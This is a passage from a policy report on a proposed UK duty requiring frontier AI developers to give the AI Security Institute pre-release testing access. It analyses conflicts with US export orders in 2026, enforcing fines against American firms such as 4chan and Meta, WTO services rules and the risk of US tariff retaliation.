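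*Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2019) is closer to a demand for access. The Court of Appeal held that an English court may order a party to disclose documents even if disclosure would break the criminal law of the party's home country. Judges should not do this lightly. They weigh the real risk of prosecution against the importance of the documents, and may limit who sees the documents to reduce that risk. Under this approach, Anthropic would have had a strong argument against giving access in June. The US order was recent, the government was clearly willing to enforce it, and confidentiality rules would not have reduced the risk because the order forbade access by AISI itself.

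In *Société Internationale v Rogers* (1958), a Swiss company suing in America failed to produce bank records because Swiss law prohibited disclosure. The US Supreme Court held that the trial judge should not have dismissed the case for that reason alone, since the company had made extensive efforts to comply and the failure was not its fault. But the Court said the judge could still draw unfavourable conclusions from the missing evidence. A British Act could similarly spare the developer a fine but still bar it from selling an untested model.

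A US government request gives a developer a much weaker excuse than a legal order, because the developer can lawfully refuse a request. In a 2003 case about Italian match manufacturers, the EU's Court of Justice held that firms were protected from penalties for past conduct that national law had required, but remained liable if the law had only encouraged it. On that reasoning, OpenAI and Anthropic could not have defended themselves in a British court in September by arguing that American law left them no choice.

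A company may also feel it has little choice about a request. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that the June order was an implicit threat to every frontier developer and that American review is voluntary "in name only". OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6, two weeks after the order to Anthropic, gives that argument some support. A court could take such pressure into account when setting a penalty, but should not treat it as a complete defence. Otherwise any US official could excuse a company from a British statute with an informal request, without identifying a legal power or defending its use in court.

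### What a UK duty could have done in June and September

A UK testing duty would have achieved very little in June. AISI already had the Mythos and Fable models before release, so a rule requiring pre-deployment testing would have added nothing. A requirement to keep providing access after launch would have applied, and AISI could have used that access to examine the reported way round the safeguards. But Anthropic could not lawfully have provided that access without a licence. Threatening to stop British sales would not have put pressure on the company because it had switched off both models worldwide.

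A British notice could have helped most by making Anthropic apply for a licence in AISI's name. Even that might have come too late, because the controls lasted 18 days, less than the minimum of 20 working days suggested earlier for the test itself.

In September a duty could have done more, but only for some of the models. It would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic did not offer in Britain. If Opus 5.5, Sol and Luna were offered there, AISI could have issued a valid notice for each, and neither company would have had a legal prohibition to cite. A market-access condition would have been even stronger, because the companies could not have sold the models in Britain in the meantime.

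Much of the September dispute was also about timing. The White House reportedly wanted to test first, not to exclude AISI permanently. Suppose an American review takes the full 30 days and AISI then needs 20 working days, which is four weeks if there are no public holidays. Together the two tests take 58 days. A developer that planned for both could launch everywhere on the same date. If it launched elsewhere as soon as the American review ended, British customers would wait about four weeks longer. That delay would cost the hypothetical developer in the earlier example about £6.9 million, plus £2 million for the test.

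The wait could be shorter if AISI were able to start testing alongside the other trusted partners. The executive order's 30 days come before release to those partners, which may itself be well before public release, so AISI could do much of its testing before the developer planned to sell the model widely.

It is less certain that a minister would have issued the notice. British officials played down the September report and negotiated, and Narayan announced the result 18 days after Politico's story. A notice during the talks might have strengthened Britain's position or ended the talks. A developer that wanted to work with AISI could at least have told the White House that British law required it to. This is probably the best argument for having the duty during such a dispute, but the events of 2026 did not test it.

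### Four provisions for a conflict with US law

Parliament could add four provisions to the basic testing duty. The table shows how each would have applied to the June and September events if it had already been in force.

| Provision | June licence requirement | September request |
|---|---|---|
| Defence for a foreign legal prohibition | Anthropic avoids a British fine | No defence, since no law prohibited sharing |
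| Duty to apply for a licence | The Commerce Department has to consider AISI's case, perhaps too late | There is no licence to apply for |
| Ban on UK release until tested | Little effect, because the models were off everywhere | Opus 5.5, Sol and Luna wait for AISI; Mythos 5.1 is unaffected |
| Exemption for AISI agreed with Washington | AISI keeps access if the US honours the agreement | AISI keeps access, or starts on an agreed date |

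A defence for developers that foreign law prohibits from complying would write the earlier suggestion on reasonable excuses into the Act and make the Act easier to justify in Washington. But a developer that disliked AISI's tests could encourage American officials to forbid them, so the defence should exclude any prohibition that the developer sought.

A duty to apply for a licence stops a developer from using the American rule as an excuse for not sharing a model. It also lets the British government support a specific application, with named testers and security measures, which US officials may find easier to approve than a general exception for foreigners. But Britain cannot make the Commerce Department answer, and an application to share one model may be pointless once its successor appears. The duty should require the developer to apply promptly and report regularly on progress, without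 penalising it if the licence is refused.

A ban on UK release until AISI has tested the model avoids a direct legal conflict, because a company can obey both the ban and a US order not to share the model by not releasing it in the UK. The ban also works when the US government makes an informal request instead of an order, which makes it the strongest of the four provisions for a case like September's. However, British businesses would lose access because two governments disagreed, and the US government would control how long the delay lasted. As with the vetted previews discussed earlier, a minister should be able to permit a limited release, and should have to publish the reasons.

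Britain could deal with the problem directly by negotiating an exemption for AISI with the US government. The letter of 26 June shows that the Commerce Department can exempt chosen partners while keeping the general restriction. An agreement could name the AISI staff allowed access, set security standards and a start date, and limit further sharing. It might also meet the White House's stated concern if AISI agreed to report serious flaws to American officials first. But Parliament cannot create an exemption from American law, and an administration that grants one can withdraw it. Britain should therefore seek the exemption without making its own statute depend on it.

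The first three provisions can go into a short clause:

> (1) A developer is not liable to a penalty so far as a foreign law or legally binding order prevents it from giving access.
>
> (2) Subsection (1) does not apply to a foreign government's request, an agreement the developer chose to make, or an order the developer sought.
>
> (3) The developer must tell the Secretary of State about the prohibition within two working days, apply for any permission it needs within five working days, and provide all access that remains lawful.
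>
> (4) Subsection (1) does not permit the developer to offer an untested model in the United Kingdom unless the Secretary of State agrees.

Subsection (2) mentions agreements because the unpublished August framework may involve them. Otherwise, a developer could agree not to share its models abroad and then use that agreement as a defence. Some secrecy rules would still bind the developer. If the NSA's test results were classified, for instance, the developer could lawfully withhold them but would still have to let AISI test the model.

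A developer may find it hard to prove that a prohibition exists, because BIS can send an is-informed letter confidentially. Bloomberg published the June letter, but a developer cannot count on a leak. The Act could let the developer show the letter to a judge in private, or accept the US government's confirmation of the prohibition to the British government. If US law prohibited even that, the developer should at least have to state that a legal restriction exists and identify the access it cannot give.

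If the Act refuses to recognise US government requests, a developer that receives a British notice might ask the White House to turn its request into an order, which could be much broader. In June, an order prompted by the Commerce Department's concern about one flaw cut off every customer in the world. Officials would need a legal basis for a new order, though, and the basis for June's was open to serious challenge. The Act should keep the strict rule but let a minister postpone a notice for a fixed period if talks seem likely to secure access sooner. The postponement should not allow the developer to launch the model in Britain before AISI has tested it.

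## Enforcing the duty against a US company

A developer breaks British law if it refuses a valid notice and no foreign prohibition excuses the refusal. Enforcement then depends mostly on what the company has in Britain, because British courts cannot enforce an order in the United States without American help.

### What Britain can do on its own territory

Collecting a fine from assets in Britain is fairly routine. The regulator gets a court judgment that turns the fine into a debt, and if the company still doesn't pay, the court can let bailiffs seize and sell its British property, according to Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn’t pay a fine*. A court can also order British customers to pay the regulator what they owe the company, and can take an American parent's shares in a British subsidiary.

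The property has to belong to a company that owes the fine. A London subsidiary normally owns the money in its bank account, so a fine on the American parent alone could not be collected from it. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can hold another company in the same group liable for a provider's breach. The clause drafted earlier makes group companies share the duty to give access, and they should also share liability for the penalty.

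A court can order a British subsidiary to do anything the subsidiary is able to do, such as hand over documents or refuse new customers, and can punish disobedience as contempt. But a subsidiary that only sells subscriptions cannot give AISI an unreleased model.

Parliament could also make managers personally liable. Katten, an American law firm, warns that the Online Safety Act can expose individuals abroad to criminal penalties, and that they may risk arrest if they travel to the UK. The United States would be unlikely to extradite them, because extradition generally requires conduct that is a crime in both countries, and refusing a British model test is not an American crime. A testing Act should punish only managers who knowingly obstruct a test, since a sales director in London may have no say in whether the company allows one. Harsher rules would encourage developers to move their senior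 staff out of Britain.

Public bodies can stop buying from a developer without American help. The government could do this quickly for new contracts, but it would need a termination clause to end existing ones. This would barely affect a developer that does little public-sector work.

British courts can also act against the companies a developer relies on to reach its customers. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can ask a court to make payment firms, advertising services or internet providers withdraw from a site. App stores could face similar orders. Blocking a web address works less well against an AI model than against a single website, because many businesses reach models through a cloud provider whose addresses also carry unrelated services. Ordering the cloud provider's British company to stop supplying the named model would be more precise. No order could recall copies of an open-weight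 model that people had already downloaded.

All these measures put pressure on the developer, but none gives AISI a working account. Under a federal statute, 28 U.S.C. § 1782, American courts can order people in the United States to provide testimony or documents for a foreign tribunal. In *Intel v. Advanced Micro Devices* (2004), the Supreme Court held that this could include proceedings before the European Commission. Once a British tribunal was considering a penalty, British officials might use the statute to obtain records of which version a developer had released. It would be much harder to use for the test itself, because a safety test before release is probably not a proceeding before a tribunal, and American judges have discretion to refuse.

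### Why American courts do not collect foreign fines

US courts have long had a rule against enforcing other governments' penalties. In *Wisconsin v. Pelican Insurance* (1888), the US Supreme Court refused to make a Louisiana insurer pay penalties that Wisconsin had won in a judgment from its own courts. The opinion applies the rule to fines for breaking a state's regulatory laws as well as to criminal sentences, and to court judgments for those fines. Otherwise, a government could enforce its penalties anywhere by putting its claim "into the shape of a judgment". Ofcom usually turns an unpaid fine into a judgment debt, which works in Britain but would therefore not help much in America.

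Calling the fine "civil" or "administrative" would not help the UK enforce it in a US court either. The U.S. Supreme Court's test in *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892) was whether a law punished an offence against the public or compensated someone who had been wronged. The law in that case made company officers who signed false statements liable for the company's debts. The Court held that the law was not penal in the international sense, because a creditor received the money. A fine for refusing an AISI test would go to the UK Treasury and compensate nobody.

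State law now governs most claims to enforce foreign judgments in the United States. Many states have adopted one of two model laws, known as the Uniform Acts, neither of which covers fines or penalties, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Foreign Judgments*. Section 489 of the Restatement of Foreign Relations Law, an unofficial summary that American judges often follow, has the same rule. The American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatement, records that a court in the Northern Mariana Islands, a US territory, relied on that section when it declined to recognise a Korean criminal judgment.

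American judges may have some discretion to enforce foreign fines, since the 1987 version of the Restatement said only that courts were "not required" to do so. But a drafter should not rely on that discretion, and Britain could hardly complain if a court refused, since English courts apply much the same rule to American penalties. A treaty could override this rule, but the existing Hague Convention on foreign judgments excludes administrative matters, as Katten points out.

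A contract might avoid the difficulty. If a developer promised in its agreement with AISI to pay a reasonable sum for withdrawing access, AISI could sue for breach of contract, and an American court would be more likely to treat the claim as an ordinary private debt. *Pelican* discusses an earlier attempt to collect foreign duties from people who had allegedly agreed to pay them, which failed because nobody proved the agreement. A contract would also be little use against a developer that had refused to deal with AISI from the start, since the developer has to be willing to sign.

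### Free speech and other objections

A developer could also object on free speech grounds in an American court. In *Matusevitch v. Telnikoff* (1995), a federal court refused to enforce a British libel judgment because it conflicted with the First Amendment. The developer could argue that a fine for releasing an untested model similarly punishes publication.

The argument has some basis in American law. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule requiring him to get a government licence to publish encryption software, and a district court accepted that the software was speech. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms and the text people use it to write, but not its weights. They still expect courts to allow a government approval scheme for new models if it has proper procedural safeguards. Their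 paper favours such schemes and considers American legislation, and no court has decided the point, so it offers only modest support for a British fine.

A duty to give testers access would be easier to defend against a free-speech challenge than a ban on release, because it doesn't stop the company from publishing anything. But Britain can enforce the ban against sales in Britain without an American court's help.

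The websites 4chan and Kiwi Farms raised several other objections in their American lawsuit against Ofcom, summarised in Katten's *Dear Ofcom, Your Case Is Legally Void And Will Make Excellent Hamster* (2026). They said Ofcom had improperly served its demands by email instead of through the treaty on legal assistance, and that the demands were an unreasonable search and denied them due process. An AI developer could raise the same objections to a demand for access to its servers, though a named contact in Britain would largely answer the complaint about service. The sites also relied on Section 230, an American law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post, but it has little to do with testing a company's own model.

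### Ofcom and 4chan

The 4chan dispute is the closest test so far of what happens when a US company with no presence in the UK refuses a UK regulator's demand. 4chan is an anonymous discussion site run by a Delaware company. About 1.4 million of its 20 million monthly visitors were in the UK, which Ofcom considered enough to bring it under the Online Safety Act.

On 14 April 2025 Ofcom demanded a copy of 4chan's assessment of the risk from illegal content. It later asked for the company's worldwide revenue, which it uses to set fines. 4chan answered neither request. Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025) sets out the penalties that followed.

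| Date of fine | Breach | Fixed fine | Further daily penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 October 2025 | Ignoring two demands for information | £20,000 | £100 for up to 60 days |
| 19 March 2026 | No effective age checks for pornography | £450,000 | £500 |
| 19 March 2026 | No adequate assessment of illegal content | £50,000 | £200 |
| 19 March 2026 | Missing terms of service | £20,000 | £100 |

The March daily penalties could run for 60 days, from 3 April to 1 June 2026. If 4chan complied with nothing, the total would be £594,000. Only the October fine, one of the smallest, was for refusing to hand something over to the regulator, which is the nearest equivalent to refusing a test.

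4chan and Kiwi Farms sued Ofcom in the federal court in Washington on 27 August 2025, before the first fine was final, to stop it from applying the Act to them. Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026 because Ofcom, as part of a foreign state, has immunity from most American lawsuits. The companies had argued that an exception for commercial activity applied, but he found that Ofcom was regulating, which private businesses do not do. *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (Curcio, 2026) reports that Contreras did not decide whether the demands violated the First Amendment or whether Ofcom could collect its fines in the United States.

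The judge said the companies could defend themselves in British courts, and could return to American courts if Ofcom tried to enforce a judgment in the US, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US court dismisses 4chan’s case against Britain’s media regulator*. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, by 4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne (2026), quotes the judge as also observing that American courts generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution, and need not enforce penal ones. Those remarks were not necessary to the ruling, so they do not bind other courts, but they match the older cases.

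AISI is part of a British government department, so it could probably claim the same immunity. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) reports that two bills in Congress, the GRANITE and HOMEFRONT Acts, would remove this immunity from foreign "censors". However, a model test would not obviously count as censorship.

Both sides claimed success. Ofcom said the American court had acknowledged its right to investigate breaches of British law. Byrne called the dispute over for practical purposes after Melanie Dawes, Ofcom's chief executive, told MPs on 20 October that foreign courts might prevent Ofcom from recovering some fines. He described this as an admission of defeat, which goes too far. LBC's *Tech firms have paid just two of 11 online safety fines* reports that Dawes also said Ofcom would pursue the money as far as it could. But by Byrne's account, Ofcom had not yet asked an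 American court to enforce any fine on 4chan.

Overall, Ofcom had collected less than 2% of the value of its fines by 6 October. It had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling more than £7 million, and two providers had paid £135,000 between them, according to a letter to a Lords committee from Ofcom's head of online safety (Griffiths, 2026, *Online Safety Act*).

Ofcom had more success changing the companies' behaviour. Later in October, Dawes said that nine of the 11 had introduced the protections Ofcom wanted or left the British market, according to LBC's *Ofcom ‘chasing down’ unpaid social media fines*. Leaving is a reasonable result for online safety because it reduces the risk to British users, but it would be a failure for a testing duty because AISI would not get to test the model.

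### How a large developer differs

4chan told the American court that it had no presence, infrastructure or operations abroad, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all have business in Britain that they would prefer to keep. Griffiths says the biggest technology companies typically have UK assets, and he expects larger firms to be more likely to pay. But most of Ofcom's early enforcement has concerned small services, so its record doesn't yet show whether a very large company would pay a very large fine.

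Large companies tend to fight in the British courts instead of ignoring the regulator. Meta, X and TikTok challenged Ofcom's demands for data on how they moderate harmful content, saying it would cost millions of pounds to collect. The High Court ruled against them on 30 October 2026. They now have to provide the data, according to LBC's *Social media giants must provide ‘vast’ amounts of data to Ofcom*. In the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Ofcom's chair told MPs that Meta was engaging with the regulator "despite suing us three times".

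The judgment would help AISI. The court let Ofcom decide what information it needed, provided the decision was rational. The court judged for itself whether the demands were proportionate, but the companies lost that argument because they had not shown how much the notices added to the cost of their existing obligations. According to Legal 500's *When Ofcom Asks For Your Data, Saying No Just Got Harder* (2026), the court did not settle the question of the cumulative effect of repeated requests. AISI would want to test every important new model, so a developer would probably raise that question eventually. AISI should keep a record of the staff time and computing each test needs.

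### A maximum fine on Meta

Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. The table below applies the same percentage to Meta, which reported group revenue of about $201 billion for 2025, almost all of it from advertising. Everything else about Meta in the table is an assumption: that it earns 3% of its revenue in the UK, that British customers owe it 45 days' worth of sales at any time, and that its other British property and cash are worth £1 billion. The exchange rate is $1.34 to the pound.

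| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | 10% × $201bn ÷ 1.34 | £15.0 billion |
| Annual UK revenue | 3% × $201bn ÷ 1.34 | £4.5 billion |
| Owed by UK customers | £4.5bn × 45 ÷ 365 | £0.55 billion |
| Other UK property and cash | Assumed | £1 billion |
| Total within reach | £0.55bn + £1bn | £1.55 billion |

On these assumptions, British courts could reach about a tenth of the maximum fine. Tripling the reachable assets would still leave more than two-thirds unpaid. The courts could keep taking the money that British customers owed Meta, but covering the rest would take all of Meta's UK revenue for about three years, and Meta would be very unlikely to keep selling on those terms. The courts might also reach less in practice, because some customers may have contracts with a Meta company outside Britain.

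Meta is already disputing how Ofcom calculates such fines. In October it told a court that the regulator had wrongly given itself the power to impose "unprecedented" penalties, according to Law360's *Meta Challenges Ofcom's Worldwide Revenue Fine Formula*. A testing Act should say whether the percentage applies to the whole group's revenue or only to its income from AI, a choice that would make an enormous difference to Meta but only a slight one to Anthropic.

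A fine well below the maximum can deter a company. The hypothetical developer in the earlier example has worldwide revenue of £30 billion a year and could lawfully keep its new model out of Britain at a cost of £45 million. Refusing a test while still selling the model there would therefore save it at most £45 million compared with complying. If it thought it had only a one-in-four chance of having to pay, a fine of £180 million, or 0.6% of its worldwide revenue, would cancel that saving. The developer sells £900 million a year in Britain, so under the same 45-day assumption its customers there would owe it about £111 million at any time. Other property worth £69 million would cover the rest of the fine.

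The government could remove most of the remaining doubt by making developers provide a bank guarantee in Britain before they launch. It could then collect from the British bank, however little property the developer kept in the country. The guarantee should apply to British and foreign developers alike, and a small one might need a lower amount. The enforcement clause could read:

> (1) A penalty is a debt, which the Secretary of State may recover from the developer or any other company in its group.
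>
> (2) The Secretary of State may require a developer to provide a bank guarantee in the United Kingdom against future penalties.
>
> (3) A court may order any person in the United Kingdom to stop supplying the model, or taking payment for it, until the developer has given access and paid the penalty.

Subsection (3) mentions payment because Ofcom cannot seek a blocking order over an unpaid fine alone. If a site has since complied or blocked British users, Ofcom has to pursue the debt without the threat of a blocking order. Griffiths asked for this to change. He also said that the court process is slow and that even an interim order needs nearly as much evidence as a full one. A testing Act could set a short timetable for the court, since a refusal to give access is much easier to prove than a failure to manage harmful content.

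### Would Britain block a model it depends on?

4chan's lawyer says his client has "already priced in" a British block. That is easy to believe, since the site has no operations in Britain, and few people there would suffer if a court ordered a block. A court order blocking a leading AI developer would do the company far more harm, but it would also hurt the British customers who had built its models into their work.

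The harm from blocking a model would depend on how quickly its users could switch to another. An office worker could use a rival's chatbot the same afternoon. A software firm might need weeks to adapt a product tuned to one model, and a bank or hospital would have to check that the replacement was safe and accurate before relying on it. Some public bodies may not even know which model runs inside the software they buy. Companies that used the blocked model to find flaws in their own systems would lose access to it, while attackers abroad would still have it.

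Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June gives only a rough idea of the effect. British customers went without Fable 5 for more than two weeks, but it had been on sale for just three days before that, so few can have depended on it. Withdrawing every model a developer sells would be much more disruptive.

The government should therefore use the order only against new models. In the earlier example, losing a new model's extra British revenue would cost the developer £1.73 million a week. If the developer also keeps half of its other British revenue after costs, blocking everything it sells in Britain would cost it about £8.7 million a week. The narrower order puts about a fifth as much financial pressure on the developer, but the developer knows that a minister is much more likely to carry it out because British customers would keep the service they already use.

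If the developer has already launched the new model without a test, the order becomes harder to use each week as customers adapt to the model. The court could stop new sales at once and give existing customers a few weeks to switch, with longer for hospitals and other essential services. The government could also require its own suppliers to show that they can change models. This would be sensible anyway, because a developer might withdraw a model for its own reasons or because the US government orders it to.

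Competition among developers makes the threat to block a model more credible. If only one developer refuses a test, its British customers can move to the others, and it may not win them back. But if every leading American developer refused at once, perhaps at the White House's request, Britain would have to block nearly all the best new models. British companies would then fall behind competitors abroad, and a minister would probably not keep the block in place for long.

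## Trade commitments and the risk of US retaliation

A British ban on untested models would restrict American exports, so the US government might complain that the ban broke trade law. A well-drafted Act could probably survive that complaint. Tariffs are the more serious risk, because the US government has threatened them over British and European technology rules without first challenging those rules before an international tribunal.

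### The WTO's rules on services

Selling access to a model over the internet is trade in services, which the World Trade Organization (WTO) regulates through the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Each country lists the services it opens to foreign suppliers, and the strictest obligations apply only to listed services. Britain's list places no limits on data processing and other computer services supplied from abroad. The list predates frontier models, so ministers could argue that it doesn't cover them, but relying on that would be unwise. In *US – Gambling* (2005), the WTO's Appellate Body held that the United States had opened its market to online betting by listing "other recreational services", although American officials said they had never intended this.

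Article XVII requires a country to treat foreign suppliers no less favourably than similar suppliers of its own. A rule that is worded the same for everyone still breaches this requirement if it shifts competition in favour of domestic firms. Article II forbids favouring one foreign country's suppliers over another's, so Britain could not test American models and exempt equally capable French or Chinese ones.

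Article VI, on domestic regulation, requires officials to apply their rules reasonably, objectively and impartially, decide applications within a reasonable time, and let foreign companies have decisions reviewed. Technical requirements should rest on transparent criteria and be no more burdensome than necessary. The fixed testing deadline suggested earlier would help meet these obligations, and the Act should add a right of appeal.

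The Appellate Body treated the American ban on online betting as a quota of zero, which the United States had promised not to impose. A testing condition is different because any developer can meet it. But if AISI lacked the staff to test foreign models, the condition would start to resemble a ban.

### Whether the duty would discriminate

The obvious American complaint is that a duty on frontier developers falls almost entirely on American companies. The EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest online platforms, has drawn the same complaint. *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, calls the Act discriminatory because it "applies in practice overwhelmingly to American companies".

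That fact alone would not prove a breach of Article XVII. The United States would have to show that the duty favoured similar British suppliers, and Britain has few. Google DeepMind would not count as one, because GATS generally treats a local company as belonging to the country of its owners. The best example for the United States would be a British firm whose smaller model fell just below the threshold but competed for the same customers.

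In *Argentina – Financial Services* (2016), the Appellate Body held that judges should not separately examine a rule's purpose when deciding whether it treats foreign suppliers less favourably. The purpose matters later, if the country relies on an exception. A threshold that happened to exempt every British competitor could therefore be discriminatory even if ministers had chosen it for safety reasons.

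The Digital Markets Act selects companies partly by turnover, market value and number of users, which tends to pick out large American firms. A testing duty can use the danger of the model instead:

> (1) Regulations must define a frontier model by its capabilities or by the computation used to train it.
>
> (2) They must not define it by the developer's nationality, revenue or number of users.
>
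> (3) The same tests, time limits and charges apply to every developer.
>
> (4) The Secretary of State must publish the reasons for the threshold and review it every year.

Training computation is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, so it should trigger only an initial assessment. AISI should also test the strongest Chinese open-weight models and publish comparable results, which would show that the threshold was not designed to single out American companies. The threshold would still mostly affect American companies because they build most frontier models, but these steps would make it much easier to defend.

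If a WTO panel still found discrimination, Britain could rely on Article XIV, which allows measures necessary to maintain public order or protect human life. The public-order exception requires a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon would surely pose such a threat, but Britain would need evidence that frontier models could provide that help.

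Britain would also have to show that no less restrictive measure was reasonably available. In *US – Gambling*, the Appellate Body did not accept negotiations with the other country as an alternative because their outcome was uncertain. The United States would have a stronger argument if it pointed to AISI's voluntary agreements, which have given the institute access to most models. Britain could reply that the agreements did not secure access to Mythos 5.1, and that the White House interrupted access in September with a request.

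The United States still lost part of the gambling case, because it had not shown that its ban applied equally to American firms taking remote bets on horse races. A testing duty that exempted British developers would be open to the same objection.

The separate security exception, Article XIV *bis*, covers military supplies, nuclear materials, and action in war or another "emergency in international relations", so it does not fit routine peacetime testing well. However, the United States would find it hard to object if Britain used the exception, because Washington has long argued that each country may judge its own security needs.

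Article VII, on recognition, lets a country accept another's licences or certificates, by agreement or on its own initiative. A country that does so must give others an adequate opportunity to negotiate similar treatment or show that their own standards are as good. Article VII concerns the authorisation of suppliers, so it may not cover tests of individual models. If it does cover them, accepting CAISI's results could oblige Britain to consider the EU's and, in principle, China's.

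The WTO could not readily enforce a ruling, whichever side won. The United States has blocked appointments to the Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019. The losing side can therefore appeal and leave the case unresolved. A sound position under GATS would help Britain argue its case and win support from other countries, but it would not stop an American tariff.

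### What Britain and the United States have promised each other

Neither of the two recent UK-US deals is legally binding. The first, the Economic Prosperity Deal of May 2025, mainly concerns tariffs and includes a 10% rate on a quota of 100,000 British vehicles. Either government can end it by written notice. Its terms appear in The American Presidency Project's *General Terms for the United States of America and the United Kingdom* (2025).

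Three of its provisions are relevant to a testing duty. Each country intends to treat the other's conformity assessment bodies, the organisations that check products against technical rules, no less favourably than its own. Both plan further mutual recognition agreements, though only for "certain industrial goods". They also intend to negotiate on digital trade and the domestic regulation of services. If Britain let private British laboratories test frontier models, American laboratories could cite the first provision and ask for the same treatment. That provision would not require Britain to accept CAISI's results.

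The Technology Prosperity Deal followed on 18 September 2025. Its full text, in The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, commits the two governments to "advancing the partnership" between CAISI and AISI. The institutes are to work on measurement and standards, improve understanding of the most advanced models' capabilities, and exchange staff. According to The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025), the deal "strengthens and refocuses" this partnership.

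That clause gives AISI no right to see an American model and no exemption from US restrictions. It also does not prevent Parliament from passing a testing Act. Hogan Lovells' *U.S./UK Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025) notes that the memorandum does not commit either government to change its laws in specific ways. But another clause mentions "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks", which American officials could cite in objecting to a testing duty.

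The technology deal takes effect only alongside "substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal. The White House invoked this condition within three months, suspending the technology deal in December 2025. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, said Britain must first make "substantial progress" in trade talks. TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal* cites a Financial Times report that US officials were frustrated with British rules on food and industrial goods, which are unrelated to AI.

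Work on the nuclear power and fusion parts of the US-UK tech deal cautiously resumed in February 2026, according to a Financial Times report covered in CNA's *US-UK tech deal cautiously restarts with focus on nuclear projects, FT reports*. The AI and quantum parts were not moving, according to an account of the same report by the Russian state news agency РИА Новости, *СМИ* (2026). By late October the revival was still only partial, the deal's future was uncertain, and efforts to agree on digital taxes and online safety had stalled, according to *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026). The deal is therefore not a reliable way to protect AISI's access.

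### American retaliation and its results

On 21 February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum on foreign treatment of American companies. In it he complained that foreign governments have "increasingly exerted extraterritorial authority over American companies, particularly in the technology sector", as quoted by RegFollower. He also threatened tariffs and other measures in response to "discriminatory or disproportionate" fines, taxes or other burdens, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Defending American Companies and Innovators from Overseas Extortion and Unfair Fines*. A testing duty could count as such a burden even without a fine.

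The main legal tool is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the US Trade Representative to act against foreign practices that are "unjustifiable, unreasonable or discriminatory" and burden American commerce, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *USTR Proposes New Tariffs Following Section 301 Investigations Into Manufacturing Overcapacity* (2026) explains. A practice can be unreasonable without breaking any treaty, so complying with GATS does not rule out action under Section 301. The administration has relied more heavily on Section 301 since February 2026, when the US Supreme Court struck down tariffs imposed under emergency powers, according to The National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!*.

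A Section 301 case usually takes months. The US Trade Representative opened investigations into manufacturing overcapacity on 11 March 2026 and proposed tariffs on 14 trading partners on 25 November. Hearings begin on 25 January 2027, more than ten months after the investigations opened. Britain is not among the 14 listed in Steptoe's *USTR Releases Its Preliminary Determination In Its Section 301 Structural Excess Capacity* (2026).

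Britain has faced a Section 301 case over technology before. Its Digital Services Tax takes 2% of the revenue that large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users. In response, the US Trade Representative announced 25% tariffs on about $887 million of British goods in June 2021, but suspended them immediately. The United States dropped the action that November, after countries agreed on how they would eventually replace such taxes, and Britain has kept collecting its tax throughout.

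The threats returned in 2026 and were much larger. In April, Trump warned of "a big tariff on the UK", according to the campaigner Lacey (2026, *The UK tax that makes President Trump furious*). In June, he threatened a 100% tariff on any country with a digital services tax (Ingham, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariff on countries that tax US tech giants*). The administration said in August that this was "not a bluff", and Britain signalled that it was willing to reconsider its tax (Ventura, 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*). Kirkwood reports that ministers offered to discuss the tax, apparently intending to replace it once a global solution existed. It was still in place in late October.

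Canada abandoned its digital tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it, while the EU has continued to enforce its technology laws. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative threatened "fees or restrictions on foreign services" and named companies including SAP and DHL, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. British banks, law firms and consultancies sell heavily to American customers, so a similar measure could hurt Britain more than a tariff on goods.

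In July 2026 the EU fined Google €890 million under its digital competition rules. Trump announced a Section 301 investigation the next day, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that week that members of Congress had already asked for an investigation into the EU's two main platform laws. The tariffs proposed on EU goods in November came from the overcapacity investigation, so they are not evidence that the United States has retaliated over the EU's digital rules.

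The administration has also used courts and sanctions. The EU fined the social network X €120 million in December 2025, and a few weeks later the State Department announced sanctions on five people, including the former EU commissioner Thierry Breton. In September 2026 the Justice Department asked to join X's appeal, according to Gulf News' *US seeks to join Musk's fight against EU fine*. A senior official accused the Commission of trying to regulate American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction". X has nonetheless moved to comply, and the Commission accepted its compliance plan in July. The Commission maintains that its laws do not target any nationality, according to Lee's *US government seeks to join Elon Musk in challenge against EU’s fine*.

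### The Apple encryption dispute

Britain's secret demand to Apple in early 2025 is a closer precedent than the tax, because it concerned access to technology. The Home Office used the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which lets ministers serve notices on companies abroad. It reportedly ordered Apple to give British investigators access to the most strongly encrypted cloud backups of users worldwide. Apple had designed those backups so that it could not read them itself.

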